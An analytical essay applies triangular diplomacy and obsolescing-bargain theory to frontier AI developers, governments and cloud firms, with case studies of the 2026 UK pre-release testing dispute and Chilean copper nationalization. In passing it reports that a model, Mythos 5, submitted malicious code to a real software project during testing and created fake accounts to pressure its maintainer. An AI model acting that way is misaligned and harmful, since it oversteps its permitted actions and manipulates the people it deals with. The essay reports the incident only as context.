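# Triangular diplomacy and state–firm bargaining theory applied to frontier AI developers

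## Companies, home states and host states

Companies that work across borders have to negotiate with governments over where they may build, what tax they pay and to whom they may sell. Political economists have studied this bargaining for more than fifty years, mostly in mining, oil and manufacturing. One of their models, triangular diplomacy, links bargaining between states, between states and firms, and between firms. The companies that build the most capable AI models are a recent and awkward case for this theory. They can spend more on the technology than most governments can, but they need permission to connect a data centre to the power supply.

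A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. In the United States, the leading ones are OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet. Meta and SpaceX also train large models. Chinese developers include Moonshot in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American companies six to nine months ahead of the Chinese ones. The commercial gap is wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a series of short studies, that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

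A developer's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law primarily governs it. A host state is any other country where it builds, sells or employs people. Both terms refer to countries, though in practice a Texan utility or a German municipality may control the permit a developer needs. Most developers are easy to classify, but Google DeepMind is harder because its head office is in London and its owner, Alphabet, is in California. The United States is the better candidate for its home state because Alphabet controls its money and chips, but Britain has power over its staff and premises that an ordinary host state lacks.

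The distinction matters because a company's nationality often differs from the location of its work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the AI supply chain as 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records which elements each country's firms supply and which its territory produces. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, while Swiss territory produces one. Vietnam's firms supply one element and its territory produces four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

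### What each side needs from the other

A developer's first need is chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Governments decide who may buy those chips through export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreigners. Chips are the most pressing need for a Chinese developer because the domestic supply is so small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American designer Nvidia.

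*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the financial effects of electricity prices and permitting delays by modelling a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. In the United States, a one-year delay in starting up costs the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less ($441 million), as would losing the usual state tax breaks ($338 million). Delay costs more because chips make up most of the expense and cost much the same everywhere, while each month of full operation initially brings in nearly $200 million. The model relies mainly on public data and many contestable assumptions, so the ranking of the factors is more reliable than the dollar amounts. If the ranking is right, a government can help a data-centre builder most by deciding on permits quickly, which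 costs the treasury very little.

Developers also want government contracts, access to markets, and legal protection. Legal protection includes liability rules they can accept, copyright law that lets them train on published work, and help from police and intelligence agencies against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. It also includes freedom from government interference. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in late September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

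In return, governments want models that few states could train themselves and that are good enough for their armies, intelligence services, hospitals and tax offices. They also want investment that brings data centres, jobs and a tax base, and they want to understand the models. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the companies hold most of the insight into their models' strengths and weaknesses, so a government may learn late of a dramatic advance or of a flaw in systems it already uses. Officials therefore value the companies' security expertise and ask for early access to models. A few weeks with a model before its release give them time to find out what damage it could do to a power grid or a bank, and to fix the weaknesses they can.

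### Who has the money and who has the chips

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined 2026 capital-spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. The companies had already spent more than $515 billion of that by then. Not all of the planned spending is for AI (Amazon's total includes warehouses), but AI data centres drive the growth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion in total into data centres this year.

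Public money looks slight beside this. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from the US government over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 alone. (That second figure is money that investors put into AI companies. It overlaps with capital spending, since the companies use much of it to rent data centres, and nobody should add the two.)

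The same comparison is misleading for China. American private investment in 2025 was 23 times the Chinese figure, which implies roughly $12 billion for China. Stanford HAI also warns that the private count likely understates Chinese spending, because government guidance funds (state-backed investment pools) put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is under $8 billion a year, which would not close the gap. But it does mean that a Chinese developer is much more likely than an American one to have the state as an investor.

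Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, says the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025.

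Bargaining over compute depends on who owns the chips as well as where they are. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier AI developers rent the chips they use from the companies that own them. Amazon, for instance, owns the Indiana complex that serves Anthropic. So when a government bargains over a data centre, it is often negotiating with a cloud company, and the developer's own position depends on a private contract that the government may never see. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, so it does not depend on such a contract.

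These numbers do not directly measure political power, though Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, comes close to treating them as if they did. He argues that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power away from governments, and that those with the leverage to govern AI are not those with the interest in doing so. Part of his evidence is that states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere, which is a real constraint. He also concedes, in a footnote, that some authoritarian governments have used technology companies to strengthen their own hold on power. Segal goes further on China, where he sees the Communist Party as plainly in command, although the interests of firms and the state do not always coincide.

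The spending figures show who pays, but not which companies or governments could block the others' plans. A company that has committed $200 billion to buildings and chips may have more to lose from a refused permit than a company with nothing to build.

### Outside options and how a deal divides

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if no deal is made, and a better outside option strengthens its position. For a developer that wants a site in one country, the outside option may be the next-best site in another. For a government that wants an AI system, it may be a rival company's model, a weaker model that the government can download and run itself, or no system at all.

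Write *c* for the company's outside option and *g* for the government's. Let *V* be the total value of the deal to both sides together, in the same units. What the deal adds is then *V* − *c* − *g*, which economists call the surplus. Let *s* be the fraction of the surplus that goes to the company, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then:

company receives: *c* + *s*(*V* − *c* − *g*)

government receives: *g* + (1 − *s*)(*V* − *c* − *g*)

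Each side gets its outside option plus a share of what the deal adds over both outside options, and the two amounts sum to *V*. If *V* is smaller than *c* + *g*, there is nothing to share, and at least one side does better by walking away. The mathematician John Nash derived the even split, with *s* at one half, in 1950. Later theorists let the share vary, chiefly with patience. The side that loses more from each month of haggling settles for less, so a builder that forgoes half a billion dollars for every year of delay is under pressure to accept a smaller share.

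The algebra implies that the company gains 1 − *s* dollars when its own outside option improves by a dollar, because the surplus left to share shrinks by that dollar. It gains *s* dollars when the government's outside option worsens by a dollar, even if its own stays the same. Each side can therefore gain by improving its own outside option or worsening the other's.

Governments are unusually well placed to worsen a company's outside option, since they can penalize it for refusing a deal. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon around the turn of 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which he reads as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate other American technology firms. In the formula, this is an attempt to lower *c*. But the American military was then using Anthropic's model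 Claude in its operations in Iran, which suggests that the Pentagon's own outside option was not very good either. Companies can also worsen a state's outside option. Segal thinks they could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation, and a state with little compute of its own would have few alternatives.

The bargaining formula is a simplification, and it fits AI deals poorly in three ways. It requires everything being bargained over to be measured in one unit, but nobody has a price for a month's warning of a dangerous model. It assumes that both sides know what the deal is worth, but the developer usually knows far more than the government. It also assumes that the terms stay fixed once agreed. After a company has made a large sunk investment, meaning money in assets that it cannot move or resell without heavy loss, its outside option is worse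 and the government has a reason to reopen the terms.

### Partner, instrument, or playing states against each other

A developer can stand in three different relations to governments, and what separates them is mostly the company's outside option.

A company is its home government's partner when the two exchange things of value and the company could refuse and still carry on its business. Friendly language and a signed agreement do not prove partnership, because a company may sign a voluntary agreement for fear of what would follow if it did not.

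A developer is an instrument of its home government when its conduct abroad follows the government's aims because it is forbidden to refuse or would lose too much by refusing. For example, a developer that keeps its models out of a rival country is an instrument if it would sell there were it not for an export rule. It is not an instrument if its managers would have stayed out anyway, on principle or because the market is poor, even if the decision suits the government.

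A company plays states against each other when it wins better terms from one state by using a credible offer from another, or a credible option of moving there. Construction times help show which alternatives are credible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to get from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A builder with sites ready in the Emirates and the United States can plausibly threaten to leave either for the other. A threat to leave Texas for Germany would have little effect, and a long war in the Gulf would also weaken a threat to move to the Emirates.

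These labels describe individual dealings, so a single company can hold all three at once. In the same month, an American developer might sell a model to its own defence department on terms it could have refused, block customers in China because the law requires it, and show one Gulf government another's offer of electricity and land. It would be a partner in the first dealing and an instrument in the second, and in the third it would be playing states against each other. A label can also change while the terms of the contract stay the same. If the defence department made it ruinous for the company to refuse the next renewal, the company would no longer be a partner in that dealing.

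## Triangular diplomacy and its three kinds of bargain

Bargains between governments and companies usually affect one another. If a defence department has a dispute with a developer, foreign ministries start to wonder whether they will still be able to buy its models next year. In the late 1980s, the business scholar John Stopford and the political economist Susan Strange developed a model of such links, which they called triangular diplomacy and set out in *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Stopford, Strange and Henley, 1991). In *States, Firms and Diplomacy*, Strange (1992) took the argument to scholars of international relations and proposed that they study firms as actors in world politics.

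### How the sides connect

State–state bargaining covers the traditional work of diplomats, such as treaties, trade talks and sanctions. In state–firm bargaining, a company negotiates with its home state or a host state over permits, taxes, contracts and rules. In firm–firm bargaining, companies use alliances, supply contracts and investments to settle who will build what and who will depend on whom.

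A triangle suggests three parties, but the model has two kinds of party and any number of each. With *n* states and *m* firms, the possible pairs are:

state–state: *n*(*n* − 1)/2

state–firm: *nm*

firm–firm: *m*(*m* − 1)/2

Ten governments and six developers make 120 pairs, and half of those join a state to a firm.

An agreement on one side of the triangle can change the outside options on another. Suppose two governments agree to keep advanced chips out of a third country. A developer that was considering a site there has lost an alternative, so it will get worse terms when it negotiates over electricity in Ohio, even though nobody from Ohio took part in the agreement.

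Strange thought firms had gained influence because they could now move production, according to *Strange*, a Middlebury guide to her article. New technology and cheaper transport and communication let them choose where to produce, so governments had to court them. AI developers fit this description only in part. They can choose among countries before they build a data centre, but their researchers, investors and legal obligations tie them to the country they started in.

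### Six propositions and three countries

Stopford and Strange (online 2009), in *The New Diplomacy*, the opening chapter of the 1991 book, began with six general propositions. In outline:

1. States now compete more for the means to create wealth inside their territory than for power over more territory.
2. The way firms compete globally changes how states compete for wealth.
3. Small, poor countries face higher barriers to entry in the industries most exposed to global competition.
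4. Diplomacy has gained two new dimensions, state–firm and firm–firm bargaining.
5. These dimensions give governments and firms more policies to choose from, and make it harder to manage several agendas at once.
6. All of this makes change more volatile and outcomes more divergent.

The claim about barriers to entry holds for AI, and the European Union's small share of the world's compute suggests that these barriers now stop rich countries as well as poor ones. The number of pairs above suggests why multiple agendas are hard to manage.

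The evidence came from more than fifty multinationals and over a hundred investment projects in Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya, countries with very different things to offer. Brazil had a large home market, and in 1984 it passed a law reserving its market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms. The Reagan administration opened a trade case the next year. In 1987 it threatened tariffs on Brazilian exports after Brazilian officials refused to let local manufacturers license Microsoft's operating system because a Brazilian company made a similar one. Brazil then made concessions. The dispute involved all three kinds of bargain: between firms over the licences, between a state and a foreign firm over the refusal, and between states over the threatened tariffs.

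Malaysia's market was much smaller, but from the early 1970s its free-trade zones attracted American chip makers that assembled components for export. The government pressed foreign companies that sold to Malaysians to share ownership with local investors, but it let many exporters keep full control. Exporters had more bargaining power because they could have assembled their chips in another country, while companies selling to Malaysians had to be in Malaysia. Kenya was in the weakest position of the three, with a small market and too little foreign currency to pay for the parts that investors needed to import.

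Stopford and Strange believed that their questions applied just as well to Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union or China. That may be right, but the three countries they studied were all hosts to foreign companies, so their research provides much less evidence about how a company bargains with its home state. This gap matters for AI because American developers conduct many of their most important negotiations with Washington.

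### Structural power

Strange had set out the theory of power behind the book in *States and Markets* (1988). She distinguished relational power, the ability to get another party to do something it otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to set the framework within which others must bargain. A government uses relational power when it bribes or threatens a company. If it decides which chips anyone may sell to a country, it has structural power over every data-centre deal there, including deals its officials never hear about.

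Susan Strange located structural power in four places: security, production, finance and knowledge. In AI, the United States is strong in all four, though not equally. It provides military protection to many countries that want American models, and its investors supply most of the private investment in AI. Its companies also hold most of the knowledge of how to train the best models. Production is more divided, because American firms design the leading chips but a Taiwanese company makes them.

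In the formula for dividing a deal, structural power affects the two outside options (*c* and *g*) and the total value (*V*) before anyone negotiates the share *s*. A skilled negotiator from a small state may therefore gain little, because the state's alternatives were already poor when talks began.

Strange later went further and wrote that on many crucial issues markets had become the masters of governments. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, quotes that passage alongside Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on how states turn corporate networks into weapons. Their example is the internet. The United States had a near monopoly on information flows, and it preferred to leave the network in private hands and exploit it for surveillance instead of working with other states to regulate it. In their view, a company's global reach can add to its home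 state's structural power. Strange's stronger claim is hard to reconcile with that, because a government that benefits in this way extends its authority with little effort instead of losing it to the market.

### Wealth and security

AI tests the first of the six propositions most severely. Stopford and Strange thought states still wanted power, but now pursued wealth as the means to it. They thought states wanted this power mainly to keep order and social cohesion at home, more than for conquest or defence. They inferred that industrial policy was beginning to override foreign and defence policy in deciding where resources went.

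Part of this still holds. No government is trying to get an AI industry by annexing territory, and many are offering land, electricity and quick permits to companies that will build. But the ranking of motives has changed, with security now placed above commercial gain. American chip designers have lost sales in China because of US export controls, and the US government accepts that loss. It also stopped Anthropic from supplying its newest models to foreigners for part of the summer of 2026, although the company would have earned money from those sales.

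Models are an unusual economic asset because the same capability creates wealth and helps attackers. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, recalls that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about Claude Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, because they feared that someone might use it to attack the financial system. OpenAI classifies its Astra model's cybersecurity capability as "critical". A finance ministry that wants such models for growth also has to think about defence, so asking which motive is stronger becomes artificial.

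In *Revisiting Rival States*, Stopford (2005) described the conditions behind the model as "seemingly benign". States had largely given up their suspicion of multinationals and were offering them generous incentives. Opinion had shifted towards seeing the companies as good for development, and fears that they would corrupt officials or meddle in domestic politics had receded. Trade negotiators were also starting to connect trade with foreign investment.

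The same incentives remain in the AI industry, but much of the goodwill is gone. Governments worry about what the models might do as well as what the companies want. Stopford and Strange's claim that states put wealth first therefore seems to fit the late 1980s better than it works as a general rule. Their argument that firms are parties to diplomacy does not depend on that claim. If anything, a government that fears attack needs the companies more, because they are the ones who can find out what a new model does.

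Stopford and colleagues also observed that multinationals were becoming harder to link to a particular nation. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have become easier to link to one, and a dispute in September 2026 shows how much nationality still matters.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests powerful models for dangerous capabilities. The leading developers have voluntarily given it access before release, and both sides gained from this. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to get round its safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences. Testing after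 release can still uncover flaws, but too late for the company to fix them before launch.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, states that Mythos shares its weights with a public version, Claude Fable 5.1, but has looser biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users. Jones reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, the first time the company had bypassed the testers before a release. Anthropic made the model available only to American organizations and said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. The institute was testing OpenAI's Astra that same week.

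On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company would comment.

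The order of events leaves some doubt about why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted the restriction. Politico described a request, and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. The official said the policy was for every new frontier model to go through American review first, yet the institute had Astra in early September. Perhaps US officials had already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. Anthropic still most likely held Mythos 5.1 back to satisfy Washington, since it publicly tied wider access to coordination with the US government.

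Britain had a poor outside option. No British law obliged the companies to hand over a model, and waiting until after release would have made the tests less useful. The government could have threatened the companies with new rules, but its dispute was with the White House. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for a reversal, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had agreed to one. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the reversal as allowing American developers to give the institute early access without running afoul of the administration.

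Narayan announced the next day that testing before release would continue. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. It is unclear what, if anything, Britain gave in return, but it did not give up its case for tighter regulation. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham still planned to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, which Trump does not favour.

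Access seems to have resumed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded its programmes for vetted users. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary published two days after the release, lists a section of the new system card on testing by the British institute. The institute must therefore have had the model by then, and almost certainly before the launch.

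The two sides had also kept working together on an older problem. In July, during the institute's cybersecurity tests, the earlier Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examines why, and Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. American officials gave the security of US systems as their reason in September, though the incident would also have given them a reason to worry about British testing.

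This episode began on the state–firm side, between the White House and the companies, and damaged another state–firm relationship, between Anthropic and the institute. Two governments then settled it. Almost none of the companies' bargaining is visible, and Anthropic, which had benefited from British testing, may have welcomed the outcome without having had to argue for it. The October settlement fits Ravi Ramamurti's two-tier bargaining well, in which governments first agree on rules and firms and host states then bargain within them. Narayan's remark fits Strange's concept of structural power, because Washington could decide whether the institute and the company had anything to negotiate about.

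### Alliances between companies, and a lawsuit

Bargaining between firms is easier to see in the market for compute. Developers that rent their chips often agree to tie themselves to the supplier as part of the deal. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A month earlier, another chip designer, AMD, had given OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, as OpenAI installed up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips.

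These are bargains over dependence as well as price. Anthropic already had Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers when it added Microsoft, so each of the three must now consider that Anthropic can buy from the other two. In October 2025, OpenAI similarly promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In the formula, the developer is paying to raise *c*. The developer may also gain a stronger position with governments, because a state that harms it also harms the large companies that have invested in it. That protection is limited, since the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even though Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in it.

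The same alliances give a government more ways to put pressure on a developer. It can refuse the cloud company a permit or restrict the chip designer's exports, and either decision affects the developer, which had no part in making it.

Companies have much less freedom to bargain with each other about slowing down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

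American antitrust law has long treated an agreement between rivals to limit output as one of the most serious offences. Plaintiffs must show more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement, because companies may act alike when they face the same danger or watch the same rivals. Public statements are hard to interpret as evidence, since four executives who each say that slowing down would be wise may be giving a sincere opinion or inviting the others to go first. A company's promise to slow down if the others do would be closer to an agreement, but such a promise would also make a slowdown possible.

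Antitrust law puts a government in the middle of what would otherwise be a firm–firm bargain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published experts' answers on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Informal approval from officials would be a weak substitute for an exemption, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that such approval does not excuse price-fixing among competitors.

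The law may also have affected the British episode. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same request from the White House, and they had a reason to coordinate, since a joint refusal would have been harder to punish than a refusal by one of them. There is no public sign that they discussed it. Companies whose lawyers already worry about talks between rivals will often deal with the government separately, which gives the government an advantage.

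### Divided governments and divided companies

The analysis so far has treated "the White House", "Britain" and "Anthropic" as single actors. Critics of bargaining models object that neither states nor firms are unified, and recent events provide plenty of evidence for this objection.

Parts of the US government have treated Anthropic in contradictory ways within one year. The Pentagon labelled it a risk while using its model. The Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models over the summer because, as Jones reports, officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards. Yet Anthropic says it developed its programme for vetted life-science users in partnership with the US government. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request about British testing. By 9 October there was also a new presidential task force, which told developers to report security incidents,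 according to The Straits Times.

American states add their own demands. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to state officials, regardless of the White House's position on regulation. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The staff who write that framework deal with California much as they deal with the EU, and neither relationship is part of a bargain with the US federal government.

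Companies are divided too. Reis argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors in their own right, because they are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Her best example is from 2018, when Google employees successfully pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. She also acknowledges signs that AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. Together, this evidence makes a modest case that workers have power over foreign policy.

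Employees resign over company policy more often than they change it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing irresponsibly to superintelligence. Jones also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed at the company. Hubinger defended its effort but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. No one has reported that either man changed what Anthropic released or which government could test it.

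The clearest case of staff and investors overruling a company's formal leadership is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The staff's threat was credible because an investor had given them an outside option, and the board had nothing comparable. A government negotiating only with the board that week would have been dealing with people who were about to lose control of the company.

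These objections change how to use the model but don't defeat it. Robert Putnam offered a good reply to the general objection in 1988 with his account of two-level games, in which a negotiator has to satisfy both the other side and people at home. Divisions at home can help the negotiator. A developer's chief executive who can show that researchers would resign over a contract may get better terms from a defence ministry, provided the ministry believes it. Divisions can also make a negotiator's promises less valuable, as when the White House gives Britain an assurance but the Commerce Department can still restrict the next model on other grounds.

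A workable rule is to treat part of an actor separately when it can block or change a deal without the other parts. By this rule, the Commerce Department counts separately because it can use export controls, and California does because it can fine a company. OpenAI's employees also counted separately in 2023. Anthropic can be treated as one party in the British episode, since its internal disagreements had no visible effect on what it gave the institute.

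### What survives of the triangle

Stopford and Strange's most useful claim for AI is that the three kinds of bargain affect one another. In September 2026, an analyst needed to follow the companies to see that a company's release decision was at stake, and the governments to explain why the institute lost access to one model and regained it for the next.

Two of the book's observations have held up less well. Security now competes with wealth as a motive, and often outweighs it. A developer's nationality also matters more than the book suggests, at least when its home state is the United States. Both corrections give the home state a larger role than it had in the studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya, but they do not make it all-powerful. The White House changed its position after a few weeks of lobbying by an ally with little compute of its own, although it could presumably change it again.

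The triangle's deeper weakness is that it shows who is bargaining but not who will win. Before October, an analyst using it could have argued equally well that Britain would regain access, because the Americans valued the alliance, or that it would not, because Britain had so little to threaten them with. Predicting the outcome requires knowing each party's outside options, which can change after a deal is signed.

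## The obsolescing bargain and the evidence for it

A deal often changes the parties' outside options. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, built a theory on this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the main product of a large research project on American multinationals. He called it the obsolescing bargain: a deal that favours a foreign investor erodes once the investor has sunk its money. Eden, in *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), recalls Vernon's complaint that almost every reader remembered the book's title and hardly anyone its contents. The title suggests that companies were overpowering states, while the obsolescing bargain explains how a state can win power back.

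### From welcome to renegotiation

Vernon had mines and oil fields in mind, mostly in developing countries. Before a company builds a copper mine, it can still go to several other countries, and it has the money, engineers and customers that the host state lacks. Nobody knows yet how good the ore is. The government therefore offers low taxes and attaches few conditions.

Then the company digs. The shaft and the smelter are sunk investments, and the government can now hold them hostage.

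Meanwhile, skills spread from the foreign company into the host economy and help local competitors to emerge, as Eden, Lenway and Schuler describe in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. After ten or twenty years, the government may have someone else who can run the mine.

The deal also starts to look worse to the government. The company's capital arrived long ago, and voters now notice profit leaving the country. If the mine has turned out richer than expected, the original terms look like a giveaway, because the risk that justified them has passed.

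Once the government thinks the company costs the country more than it brings in, it asks for better terms. It may raise taxes, demand a share of ownership or, in extreme cases, take the mine. In his last book, published in 1998, Vernon imagined host governments asking "What have you done for me lately?" By then he expected home governments to ask the same question.

### The arithmetic of a plant that cannot move

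Suppose a project yields 100 a year, the company could earn 40 elsewhere, and the host could get 30 without the company. The deal then adds 30. If the two sides split that gain equally, the company gets 40 + 15 = 55 and the host gets 30 + 15 = 45.

Now the company builds the plant and cannot move it. Its outside option falls to 0 and the surplus rises to 70. If the host reopens the deal, the company gets 35, which is less than the 40 it could have earned elsewhere. A company that foresees this will not build without guarantees, which leaves the host with 30 instead of 45. The host would gain from promising to keep the terms, but once the plant exists, it has a reason to break that promise.

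Small changes in the outside options make a large difference:

| Situation | Company's outside option | Host's outside option | Company gets | Host gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before building | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| After building | 0 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| After building, and the host has learned to run the plant | 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| After building, with insurance that pays 10 if the host seizes the plant | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
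| After building, if losing the company would cost the host 10 more | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Insurance worth 10 is just enough to make the project worth building, and so is an extra cost of 10 to the host.

The example treats renegotiation as immediate. In practice it may take years, which helps explain why companies kept opening mines in countries where they expected trouble. If the company gets 55 for the first quarter of the plant's life and 35 for the rest, it averages 40 and breaks even. Because money received early is worth more, a slightly shorter period at 55 would be enough. A host can also pay in advance, with a grant or free land that it cannot take back.

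The evidence is harder to interpret if companies expect renegotiation. A company may accept generous early terms knowing that they will get worse, so worsening terms do not prove that it misjudged the host. Companies may also have avoided the projects most exposed to renegotiation, and a study of existing plants would miss those.

### Copper in Chile

The nationalizations of the early 1970s gave Vernon's theory its best evidence, and Chile became the classic case. In *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, Moran (1973) compared two American copper companies in Chile, Kennecott and Anaconda, using company reports and interviews with senior managers in New York and Santiago. The Chilean government nationalized both companies' mines in 1971, but the companies had prepared for it differently.

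Kennecott had long expected nationalization and put little new money into Chile. *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), a blog post, puts Kennecott's gross investment there between 1945 and 1965 at $53 million, compared with $347 million for Anaconda. By the mid-1960s, Chile brought in 13% of Kennecott's earnings and 67% of Anaconda's.

When President Eduardo Frei's government wanted a stake in Chile's copper mines, Kennecott sold it 51% of El Teniente, the largest underground copper mine in the world, for $80 million. Kennecott lent that money to the new joint venture to expand the mine, insured the loan with the US government, and had the Chilean state guarantee it under New York law. The venture raised another $45 million by selling European and Japanese institutions the right to collect payment for future copper. Kennecott's head of Chilean operations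 wanted any expropriation to upset "customers, creditors, and governments on three continents." Insuring the loan improved Kennecott's outside option, and bringing in foreign creditors made Chile's worse. Anaconda kept full ownership of its two main mines until 1969, when it agreed to sell 51% of them.

Salvador Allende, a socialist who had campaigned on nationalizing the mines, became president in November 1970. The Chilean Congress approved the takeover unanimously the following July.

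By Moran's count, Kennecott had a net worth of $69 million in Chile in 1964, took about $115 million in profits by 1970, and left with at least $93 million in compensation. Eden and colleagues summarize the outcome as nearly full compensation for Kennecott and none for Anaconda.

That summary needs correcting. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) re-examines the Chilean government's calculations. The government offered to pay each mine's book value (what the assets had cost, less wear) minus "excessive profits", which it defined as profits above 12% of book value in any year since 1955. By this method, El Teniente owed Chile $310 million and Anaconda's two main mines owed $78 million. Anaconda was due $10 million for a newer mine, and Kennecott was due nothing.

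The $93 million in Moran's figures was the $80 million loan plus interest, so it was the price of the 51% that Kennecott had already sold. Moran noted that the company was still claiming about $178 million for the rest. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in autumn 1972, Kennecott's chairman said that Chile decided to repay the loan only after the company took legal action.

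Chile reached final settlements with the companies in 1974, after a military coup had overthrown Allende and brought in a government that wanted good relations with Washington. Anaconda received $253 million of the $325 million it claimed (78%), and Kennecott received $68 million of $276 million (25%). These percentages are not directly comparable, because Kennecott had already received payments on its loan, while Anaconda's total may include money that Chile owed for the shares it bought in 1969.

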